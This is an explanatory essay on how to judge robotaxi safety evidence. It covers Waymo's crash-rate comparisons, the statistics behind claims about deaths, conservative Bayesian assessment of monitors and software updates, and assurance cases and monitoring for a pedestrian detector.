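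CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) objects that Waymo should compare its vehicles with newer cars, which have better safety features. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains little of the difference.

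Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Waymo's cars were empty for nearly half of their miles in the IIHS study, according to 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026). Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy even in an empty car. The airbag comparison is the stronger reply because it shows the same 82% reduction as the injury comparison.

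Waymo also raises the human benchmark for injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32% of them to the police. Waymo acknowledges that this share may differ between cities. Without the adjustment, human drivers would be expected to have about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries have no such adjustment.

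Crash rates are higher late at night, but time of day is harder to adjust for because the human mileage data are annual averages. CleanTechnica reports that the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted two newer Waymo studies on the effects of time and location.

Waymo also supplies its own mileage, which no national rule requires it to publish, and the IIHS researchers relied on the same figures. But Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to hide an injury rate equal to that of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids relying on mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. If one type falls proportionally more than the total, it becomes a smaller share of crashes, and the paper finds that this approach agrees in direction with the rate comparison. But the mix cannot show whether the total is low, because a fleet that had every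 type of crash twice as often would have the same mix.

These objections limit where the reduction in injury crashes applies, but none comes close to cancelling it. The vehicles drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's results also include almost no driving in snow and exclude freeways, so they cannot show how safe its vehicles are near the closed freeway lanes that led to two recalls.

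### Why deaths take longest

An outcome that happens often produces enough events for a comparison within a short distance. Dividing 3.00 by each human rate gives the distance that a fleet would have to drive without any such event to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 271.3 million miles | Event-free distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
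| Injury crash | 3.77 | 1,024 | 0.8 million miles |
| Airbag crash | 1.61 | 437 | 1.9 million miles |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 58 | 14 million miles |
| Death | 0.0109 | 3 | 275 million miles |

The crash rates are Waymo's local benchmarks, but the death rate is the national one from the RAND report, so the last row is only a rough guide to Waymo's cities.

In 2016, Paddock said that even 10 million miles would be too few for statistical conclusions about safety, according to Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self driving cars*. Paddock was right about deaths but too pessimistic about injuries. An earlier paper by Waymo's researchers found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. Another 264 million miles have changed the estimate by two percentage points, while making it far more precise and extending it to more cities.

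Even 271.3 million miles are too few to show that a system causes fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths and includes them in the category of serious injuries.

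Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since both often result from speeding, drunk driving or distraction. Waymo also ran simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

But crashes between human drivers cannot reveal kinds of failure that only software would cause. Suppose a software fault killed one person every 100 million miles. It would have added about three crashes to Waymo's 183 injury crashes, too few to notice, yet it would cause almost as many deaths per mile as all human errors combined.

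### The least confidence an assessor can justify

The RAND calculation uses only the driving record. Bayesian inference can also include what an assessor already knows, such as test results or experience with similar systems. The assessor expresses that knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the driving record. The assessor can then state, for example, that the failure rate is below a given limit with 95% probability. But nobody can justify the probability that the prior assigns to every possible rate.

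*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then searches all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a robotaxi causes at most 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and wants 95% confidence that it causes fewer than 1.09. Nobody dies in m miles. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 0.5, because a clean record is less likely at that rate than at any lower one. It puts the other 10% just above 1.09, because that is the unacceptable rate most likely to produce a clean record. The least confidence is then:

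**0.9 × e^(−0.5m) / [0.9 × e^(−0.5m) + 0.1 × e^(−1.09m)]**

where m is in hundreds of millions of miles. This reaches 95% after about 127 million miles, less than half the RAND distance. An assessor who began only 60% sure would need about 430 million. Good evidence from before the test can therefore replace a great deal of driving, but the result is only as sound as the reasons for the 90%.

### One failure after 900 billion successes

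A log may record that a system failed without recording how. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much this omission affects a safety assessment. Data fidelity is how much relevant detail the operational data keep, and here that detail is the type of failure.

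A safety monitor might check each manoeuvre the driving software proposes and either allow it or intervene. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. Each decision counts as one trial, however many sensor readings went into it. To label an intervention as right or wrong, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, as they do when a test driver takes over.

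Salako and Muhammad gave their assessor these beliefs:

- The monitor has a 90% chance of meeting its target, a total failure probability of at most 1.09 in 10 billion per decision.
- Neither type of failure can have a probability below 10^−15, because no real monitor is perfect. They also studied an assessor with weaker knowledge, who sets a minimum only for the two types combined.

The assessor wants 95% confidence that the total failure probability is below some limit. The chance of a run without failures depends only on the total failure probability, not on how it is divided between false alarms and missed hazards. So as long as the monitor never fails, missing failure types make no difference, and all the assessors need the same number of successes.

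The picture changes after one failure. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion (9 × 10^11) correct decisions. That is just enough for 95% confidence in a limit about 0.8% above the target. The next decision is wrong. Their formulas give these results:

| What the assessor knows | Confidence after the failure | Further successes needed to return to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| A failure occurred, type unknown | 94.96% | About 9 billion |
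| The failure's type, with a minimum probability for each type | 0.02% | About 14 trillion |
| The failure's type, with a minimum only for the total | Zero | No number is enough |

Salako and Muhammad round the middle figure to 10^13 and describe it as three orders of magnitude above the result from the coarse log. For a fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day and running the monitor ten times a second, the wait would be about nine days based on the coarse log and about 35 years with the failure type known.

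Suppose the failure was a false alarm. An assessor with the detailed log could hold the worst-case belief that nearly all of a good monitor's failures are missed hazards, while nearly all of a bad monitor's are false alarms. The probability of a false alarm is then 10^−15 for the good monitor and about 1.1 × 10^−10 for the bad one. The bad monitor is about 110,000 times as likely to raise a false alarm, so confidence in the monitor collapses after a single one.

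The coarse log hides this possibility because it records only "a failure". A failure is about 0.8% more likely from a monitor just over the limit than from one that exactly meets the target, so seeing one in the log hardly changes confidence.

With the weaker knowledge, the assessor could even believe that a good monitor never raises false alarms. A single false alarm would then make the assessor certain that the monitor is not good, and no later success could change that conclusion.

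More detail can justify less confidence because the method finds the least favourable prior only for the evidence and model it receives. If the evidence omits the failure type, the method gives the most cautious answer for that incomplete evidence, which may be less cautious than the answer it would give with the failure type included. Salako and Muhammad cite a similar finding by Peter Popov that an assessment which ignored a vehicle's different operating modes was sometimes less cautious than one that included them.

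The result is a warning about worst cases, not a prediction. The least favourable prior depends on which failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad argue only that an assessor could have held such extreme beliefs without contradicting the stated evidence, not that anyone should hold them.

The thousandfold gap also depends on the length of the first run. If the assessor had wanted only a limit twice the target, about 7 billion successes would have been enough. After a failure at that point, the same formulas require about 50 billion further successes with the coarse log and about 110 billion with the detailed one, little more than twice as many.

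### Taking the minimum over failure types

Salako and Muhammad propose a simple way to handle logs that don't record failure types. The assessor lists every combination of types that fits the number of failures, calculates the least confidence for each, and uses the lowest result. For example, two unlabelled failures could be two false alarms, two missed hazards, or one of each, so the assessor does three calculations.

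This works because, for any single prior, the confidence from the coarse log is a weighted average of the confidence from each possible combination. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it, so the minimum is at least as cautious as the coarse result. With the weaker prior knowledge, the minimum is zero after any failure.

Finding out what type of failure occurred may not reduce the number of further successes needed. In the example, false alarms and missed hazards have the same minimum probability, so either would require 14 trillion. Better knowledge of each type would help. If tests justified a minimum of 10^−11 for false alarms, 10,000 times higher than before, an assessor who knew that the failure was a false alarm would need about 3 trillion further successes. That is still a very long run, because the number depends on the logarithm of the minimum.

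Salako and Muhammad state several limits. Their failure targets are illustrative, not derived from vehicle safety requirements. Their model counts decisions, and there is not yet a way to convert its results into crashes per mile. It treats all failures of one type as equally serious, ignores near misses, and assumes that the labels and failure counts are correct. The main calculations also treat successive decisions as independent, which is unlikely to be true for a monitor that runs many times a second.

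### When a longer clean run lowers confidence

Successive decisions resemble each other because conditions persist. A monitor may work through months of dry weather and then fail repeatedly in the first heavy snow. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this situation by letting the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous trial failed.

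Salako and Muhammad applied a similar model to their monitor, with a limit of 1 failure in 100 decisions and a target of 1 in 10,000. Their assessor had some doubt that decisions were independent. As the failure-free run grew, the minimum confidence rose at first, then fell towards zero. Stronger belief that decisions were independent and that the monitor met the target delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

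A simplified example shows why. Suppose an assessor considers three possibilities before the test:

- With 90% probability, the monitor meets its target exactly. It fails on 1 decision in 10,000, independently each time.
- With 9% probability, it fails on 2 decisions in 100, independently each time.
- With 1% probability, it also fails on 2 decisions in 100 overall, but the failures come in long runs. After a success, the next decision fails only once in a million times.

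Only the first possibility meets the limit of 1 in 100. Here is the assessor's confidence in it after a run with no failures:

| Failure-free decisions | Confidence that the monitor meets the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 98.8% |
| 10,000 | 97% |
| 50,000 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% |

A thousand successes in a row almost rule out the monitor that fails at random 2% of the time. As the clean run continues, the good monitor also becomes a less likely explanation, because it should fail about ten times in 100,000 decisions. The monitor whose failures come in long runs has about a 90% chance of making that many decisions without failing. An extremely long clean run is therefore better explained by favourable conditions that have not yet ended than by a good monitor.

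This fall in confidence depends on the assessor giving no credit to the possibility that the monitor is much better than its target, which would also explain a long clean run. That is a harsh assumption, and an assessor with good reason to believe the monitor is nearly perfect would not lose confidence in this way. In practice, a team should vary its test conditions. If a monitor's failures come in long runs, a hundred tests of 1,000 decisions each, in different weather and on different streets, would give it many more chances to fail than one test of 100,000 decisions on the same dry roads.

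### What a software update does to earlier evidence

Strictly speaking, miles driven by one version of the software are evidence only about that version. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant updates, or between significant changes in the operating environment. An update can make a system worse even if its developers expect an improvement, as happened when a new Waymo release caused vehicles to pass stopped school buses.

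Waymo's comparison combines all its releases. The company says that dividing the miles by release would leave too few for statistical comparisons, and that studies of older technologies such as automatic emergency braking often combine products from several manufacturers. Recent miles also make up a large share of the total because the fleet has grown quickly. Combining releases is reasonable for measuring Waymo's overall effect on safety, but it can hide a bad release. If the latest version covered only the last 10% of the miles and crashed twice as often as its predecessors, the combined crash rate would rise by 10%.

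Waymo uses a separate process to decide whether each new release is safe enough, and uses the crash comparison to check that process after deployment. The record of earlier releases supports the process that approved them, which gives some reason to trust the next release approved the same way.

Earlier miles can also support a new version directly if the assessor has evidence about the change. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version met a safety limit, and 98% confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. In the worst case, the 5% and 2% doubts don't overlap and add up to 7%, so confidence that the new version meets the limit is at least 93%. More miles with the old version could raise this figure, but not above 98%, because the remaining doubt is about the update and only tests of the update can reduce it.

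Given that doubt, a developer can release the update gradually so that any early failure affects fewer people. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a small fleet drives first and each period of safe operation justifies a somewhat larger one.

A large fleet can quickly test how an update affects frequent outcomes. Waymo's total grew from just over 220 million miles in March 2026 to 271.3 million in June, or about 17 million a month. At the fleet's current injury-crash rate, it would have about 11 such crashes over that monthly distance. An update that doubled the rate would raise the number to about 23 and would probably stand out within a month, though one that raised the rate by 20% would not. For deaths, the same fleet would need about 16 months on unchanged software to drive 275 million miles without one.

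## How can an assurance case justify relying on data?

A developer has to decide whether to release new software before it has its own driving record, when much of the evidence comes from test data. An assurance case divides the claim that the software is safe into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. It should also include defeaters, which are reasons that would undermine a claim or a step in the argument if they were true.

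### A claim about pedestrians

"The detector finds pedestrians reliably" is too vague to test. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derives a precise requirement for a similar task, detecting stop signs:

1. Engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable.
2. They use the number of signs along that distance to calculate the acceptable chance of missing any one sign.
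3. The car's speed and worst-case braking determine how early it has to detect the sign.
4. The camera's frame rate and the decision software determine how many frames need a correct detection.

The result is a requirement to detect the sign in 95% of frames in which one exists within 80 metres.

A limit on frames would be risky for pedestrians. A detector that loses sight of every person in one frame out of 20 meets it, and the car would normally see the person again a fraction of a second later. But a detector that never sees 1 person in 20 meets it too. The claim here therefore counts people instead of frames:

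**Within its ODD, the detector misses at most 1 in 100 pedestrians in each of four conditions: dry days, wet days, dry nights and wet nights.**

Suppose the ODD covers city streets at up to 50 km/h, without snow or fog. At that speed, a car that starts braking after half a second and slows at 4 m/s² needs about 31 metres to stop on a wet road. A pedestrian in or beside the lane therefore counts as missed if the detector has not reported them by the time they are 35 metres away. If someone comes into view closer than that, the detector has 0.3 seconds to report them. A person is in view when at least 30% of them is visible.

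The limit of 1 in 100 is an illustration, and an acceptable limit would depend on what else in the car could detect the person. The case needs a separate claim about false alarms, because a detector could avoid missing anyone by reporting pedestrians everywhere.

The company tests the detector on 3,000 independent encounters in each condition. The detector performs worst on wet nights, when it misses 18 people, or 0.6%. The upper 95% confidence limit is about 0.9%, so the result meets the claim.

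### Five supporting claims

That calculation is only as good as the data behind it. The case needs five supporting claims, each of which has possible defeaters:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encounters represent the ODD | Random sampling across streets, hours and weather | All the wet nights had light rain | Rainfall records for each drive, and new drives in heavy rain |
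| The labels include nearly everyone | A second team relabels a random sample | Both teams used camera images and overlooked the same people in dark clothes | Relabelling with lidar and with later frames, when the person is closer |
| The sensors work as well in service as in the tests | Calibration records and comparisons with lidar | Staff cleaned the test cars' lenses every morning | Tests on cars at the end of a normal shift |
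| The test data are independent of development | No test street appears in the training data | Engineers tried 20 versions on the same test set and kept the best | A new test set, which they use once |
| The company will notice if the claim stops being true | Regular audits of pedestrian encounters | The audit selects moments when the detector reported someone, so it excludes complete misses | Random moments of driving, which people label without seeing the detector's output |

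A small labelling error can overturn the result. Suppose the wet-night test really included 3,061 pedestrians, but the annotators overlooked 61 of them, and the detector missed 30 of those 61. The detector then missed 48 pedestrians instead of 18, and its true miss rate is 1.6%. Annotators often overlook the same people that are difficult for a detector to identify, so a 2% labelling error can hide most of the misses.

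Reusing a test set also weakens it. With 3,000 encounters, a detector passes if it misses no more than 20 people. A version whose true miss rate is exactly 1% has about a 3.5% chance of passing by luck. If engineers try 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%, assuming their results are independent. The real chance would be lower because similar versions tend to miss the same people, but it could still be well above 3.5%. Hawkins helps to prevent this by having people who took no part in development create the final test data.

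Representativeness is hard to achieve because conditions can combine in many ways. Hawkins lists six features that could affect a sign detector, such as rain, fog and glare, with three or four levels each, giving 1,728 combinations. The example has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, which averages less than one image of each kind per combination. Some combinations are impossible, but many of the others would still have few or no images. Hawkins finds too few images with heavy rain and proposes adding synthetic ones. The assurance case then needs a further claim that synthetic rain affects the detector in the same way as real rain.

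Suppose an assessor has a 2% doubt about each of the five supporting claims and sees a 5% chance that the test result was due to luck. In the worst case, these doubts do not overlap, so they total 15%. Collecting ten times as many encounters in the same way could remove nearly all of the 5%, but none of the 10% that comes from the supporting claims.

### Principles for data safety

Several methods help engineers find such supporting claims before they have collected the data. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, set out principles that they consider constant across industries and projects. Faulkner adapted these for data in 2020:

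1. Define safety requirements that address how data contribute to hazards.
2. Preserve the intent of those requirements when breaking them down into more detailed ones.
3. Satisfy the requirements.
4. Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour.
5. Establish confidence in proportion to how much the data contribute to hazards and risks.

Applying the second principle would reveal the problem with counting frames. The intent is to avoid missing people, but a detector can meet a target of detecting people in 95% of frames and still miss 1 person in 20 entirely.

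The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network, develops these principles in its *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) and adds a sixth, that engineers must maintain the other five through every change, reuse and new purpose. To conform, an organisation has to monitor changes in how people use the system, reassess the system's safety where necessary, and consider missing and hidden data.

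The guidance lists 24 properties of data whose loss could create a hazard. One is the "Goldilocks" property of having neither too much data nor too little. In one example, engineers had designed the error checks on a high-speed data link to catch occasional errors. When a faulty transmitter filled the link with random noise, several messages a second passed the checks by chance, with potentially lethal results. A 16-bit check accepts about 1 random message in 65,536 regardless of how many arrive, so 200,000 random messages a second would produce about three that look valid.

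Data may also reach systems they were not designed for. The University of York's *Chronic unease* (2020), by Faulkner and Mark Nicholson, warns that data often cross organisational boundaries unchecked, and proposes interface agreements to manage this. If the pedestrian test data came from a supplier, an agreement could require the supplier to report any change of camera or labelling tool.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument, and engineers can return to an earlier stage if they find a problem. If verification showed that the detector missed wheelchair users, for example, they might need new data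 requirements as well as more training.

### What the standards require

Four standards cover different parts of the problem:

| Standard | Edition | Main requirements or guidance relevant to data |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | 2024 | Manage each dataset throughout its life, analyse how its weaknesses could cause harm, and trace dataset requirements to safety requirements |
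| ISO 21448, on hazards in systems that work as designed but not well enough | 2022 | Find conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, such as glare, test known and unknown scenarios, and monitor the system in use |
| UL 4600, on autonomous products | 2023 | Build a safety case on valid evidence and monitor indicators linked to its claims |
| ISO/IEC 5259, on data quality for analytics and machine learning | Parts 1 to 5, 2024–2025 | Define quality measures and manage data quality through set processes and governance |

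None of these standards sets a minimum number of images or a maximum miss rate for every pedestrian detector. This flexibility is sensible because a delivery robot at walking speed and a car at 50 km/h need different limits. But it means a developer can follow a standard's process and still choose a weak target.

### Turning properties into tests

ISO/PAS 8800 lists nine properties of a safe dataset: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality (whether the data are still current), traceability and verifiability. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, by Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm, shows how to turn such properties into requirements that a program can check.

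Engineers first look for weaknesses in the data that could cause harm. In a hazard and operability study, they apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to a dataset, which can reveal problems such as a lack of examples of pedestrians at night. They then write a requirement to address each weakness, link it to the safety requirement it supports, and define a pass-or-fail test.

In the paper's worked case, the training and validation data must contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. A dataset of 11,000 images fails if 1,500 of them were never annotated. Deleting those 1,500 would leave only 9,500 images, which is too few.

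Another requirement allows at most 70% of a pedestrian to be hidden. A sample recorded as 70% still fails if the annotator measured it incorrectly. A program that reads only the recorded number would miss that error, so someone has to remeasure a subset of the images.

Abbaspour and colleagues also propose using engineers' experience to guess likely failures. For example, engineers may suspect that a vision system will mistake shadows for obstacles. They can then look for real examples, generate more in a simulator and add both to the test data.

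These tests are precise, but they establish only that the data meet the requirements. Ten thousand annotated images of one sunny street would pass the test for size and annotation, so reviewers in the worked case also check whether 10,000 images are enough for the ODD. The 70% limit means that the pedestrian claim excludes a child who is 80% hidden behind a van. The safety case therefore needs another argument that such people are protected, perhaps that the car slows down beside parked vans.

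Abbaspour and colleagues also examined the evidence that publishers of well-known datasets provide. The papers behind KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset explicitly document the data's integrity, correctness, traceability and verifiability. They give only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness, and the nuScenes and Waymo papers give no evidence of independence. The pedestrian claim depends on these properties, although the gaps in evidence do not prove that the data are bad. One study found that the training and test data in nuScenes and Argoverse 2 often cover the same places. Mapping software performed significantly worse when the researchers separated the data by location.

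### Evidence that distinguishes good data from bad

Assurance 2.0, a framework that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in 2020, aims to make it harder to fill assurance cases with weak evidence. It keeps the claims, arguments and evidence of earlier methods and, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), adds reusable theories and explicit defeaters. A theory justifies a type of step in the argument. For example, the statistical rule that turned 18 misses in 3,000 encounters into an upper limit of 0.9% could serve as a theory, and one of its conditions would be that the encounters are independent.

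*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) explains that Assurance 2.0 also uses confirmation theory and considers whether the top claim is the right one. Confirmation theory compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose an assessor is initially 50% sure that the pedestrian labels are good enough, and considers two pieces of evidence:

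| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the labels are good | Chance if they are bad | Assessor's new confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every annotator completed the training course | 99% | 95% | 51% |
| A blind check of random images found almost nobody missing | 90% | 5% | 95% |

The probabilities are invented, but they show that a training certificate is weak evidence, because a company with bad labels would probably have one too. Hawkins's stop-sign case includes staff training and random checks of the labels, and the checks are much more informative.

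*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* reports that it is still difficult in this framework to measure confidence, manage leftover doubts, handle defeaters in practice and avoid confirmation bias. Calculations like those in the table can also make guesses look more rigorous than they are.

### A good process with bad data

Critics argue that an assurance case can document a process without showing that the data are valid. For example, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, and they missed a serious fire hazard that their analysis should have revealed.

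Hawkins's illustrative stop-sign example shows how a dataset could meet one requirement and still be incomplete. The vehicle is meant for British roads, but the images come from Germany. One requirement allows only signs found on British roads, so the team removes images of any others. The remaining images meet that requirement, but the dataset still lacks British signs that aren't found in Germany.

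Explicit defeaters can make such gaps easier to find, but they can also become a formality. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that superficial arguments and "confidence-inflating" defeaters often undermine the evaluation of assurance cases, and that people can manipulate confidence scores to create an illusion of rigour. It recommends recording the reason for each defeater, its possible impact and the assumptions behind it. This record matters most when a team dismisses a defeater. If the team recorded that it dismissed the heavy-rain defeater because "rain is rare here", a reviewer could check that reason against weather records, and reopen the defeater if the service moved to a wetter city.

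The main reply to the critics is that anyone can try to refute an assumption once it is explicit. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, studied this in research on systems that combine software with physical machinery. They describe an assumption as a bridge between a result about a model and a fact about the real system:

**result about the model + true assumptions → guarantee about the real system**

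If an assumption is false, the guarantee that depends on it is no longer justified, although the system might still be safe. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, leaving out statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably" because no observation could refute them. They found that authors often specified assumptions about sensing and perception too loosely and rarely stated assumptions about neural networks explicitly.

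Evidence can't contradict the claim "The test data are representative" unless someone specifies what "representative" means. "The cars will not operate at night in more than 4 millimetres of rain an hour" is much better, because weather records can contradict it.

This reply answers only part of the criticism, because developers cannot monitor an assumption that nobody has written down. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, identify gaps between the assurance of AI-based autonomous systems and that of conventional safety-critical systems. They analyse the causes of uncertainty in the assurance arguments and propose extensions to conventional methods. They expect only that combining these extensions in one framework may somewhat reduce the gaps. For the pedestrian detector,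 the remaining uncertainty would include conditions that nobody thought to list.

### Monitoring a claim in service

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) shows how monitoring can change confidence in a claim while a system operates. The method uses safety performance indicators, a concept from UL 4600. Each indicator is tied to a claim and compares a measurement with a threshold, so crossing the threshold is evidence against that claim. Leading indicators, such as a rise in uncertain detections, can give a warning before anyone gets hurt. Lagging indicators, such as crashes, measure harm or failures that have already happened.

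One example is a detector for traffic cones. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66%. In a driving simulator, a monitor then checks ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.

With so much earlier data, counting new failures in the ordinary way would lower confidence slowly. If the detector failed in all ten frames, adding ten failures to the test record would lower the success rate only to 95.27%. The researchers therefore add a penalty that immediately moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations. Confidence then recovers gradually if no more violations occur.

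The penalty is useful as an alarm, but the resulting score is not an ordinary probability that the claim is true. Herd and Heinemann state that they chose a quick response over exact Bayesian updating. They also assume that successive groups of ten frames are independent, although a hidden cone may stay hidden for several groups. The simulator supplies the monitor with the position of every cone, but a car on a real road needs another source of evidence, such as lidar or later labelling by people.

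### Narrowing or withdrawing a claim

Suppose the company puts the pedestrian detector into service and audits 2,000 random encounters each month, which human reviewers label from camera and lidar data. In October the detector misses 6 people in 120 encounters on wet nights, a rate of 5%, even though its overall rate of 0.6% (12 misses) looks fine. If the true rate on wet nights were 1%, six or more misses would occur in only about 1 in 720 such audits.

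Weather records show that all six misses happened in heavy rain, while the original test drives had only light rain. The defeater about rain has turned out to be true, and the company should respond in four steps:

1. It withdraws the claim for wet nights and stops operating the cars in those conditions. Changing the document alone would protect nobody.
2. It checks what else depends on the same evidence. If the wet-day tests also had only light rain, that claim has lost its support too, even if the audit found no misses on wet days.
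3. It looks for the cause. If reflections from wet roads confuse the camera, the problem may also occur on dry nights after a storm.
4. It restores the claim only after passing a new test. Engineers can use the six misses to improve the detector, but not to test the improved version. For 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, they would need about 299 independent encounters in heavy rain at night without a miss, or about 473 with one.

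The company might later restore the claim for light rain only, if the cars can measure rainfall and stop operating before it gets too heavy. A limit such as "except where pedestrians are hard to see" would be useless, because the car cannot recognise those situations in advance. It would also let the company excuse every future failure to detect a pedestrian.

Other findings call for different responses:

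| Finding | Effect on the case | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The labelling tool deleted small boxes from the test data | The measured miss rate is unreliable in every condition | Withdraw the whole claim until annotators have corrected the labels and engineers have repeated the test |
| Some cars have a new type of camera | The tests do not cover those cars | Suspend the claim for those cars |
| No audit data arrived for a month | Nobody knows whether the claim is still true | Restore the audit, and suspend the claim if the gap exceeds a limit set in advance |
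| One miss, in a condition with thousands of successes | The rate may still be below 1% | Investigate the miss, but keep the claim if the evidence still supports it |

The company should set these rules before the data arrive, because a service that earns money creates pressure to explain bad results away. The rules also have to allow for chance. If the detector's true miss rate were exactly 1% in all four conditions, a rule that raised a false alarm in 1 in 20 checks would raise one about every five months. A rule with a false alarm rate of 1 in 200 would raise one about every four years, but would take longer to detect a real problem. The company could use the more sensitive rule to start an investigation and the stricter one to take cars off the road. Herd and Heinemann similarly suggest that some responses should wait until a drop in confidence has lasted for a set period. If a confirmed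 miss nearly hurt someone, the company should act without waiting for either rule to trigger.
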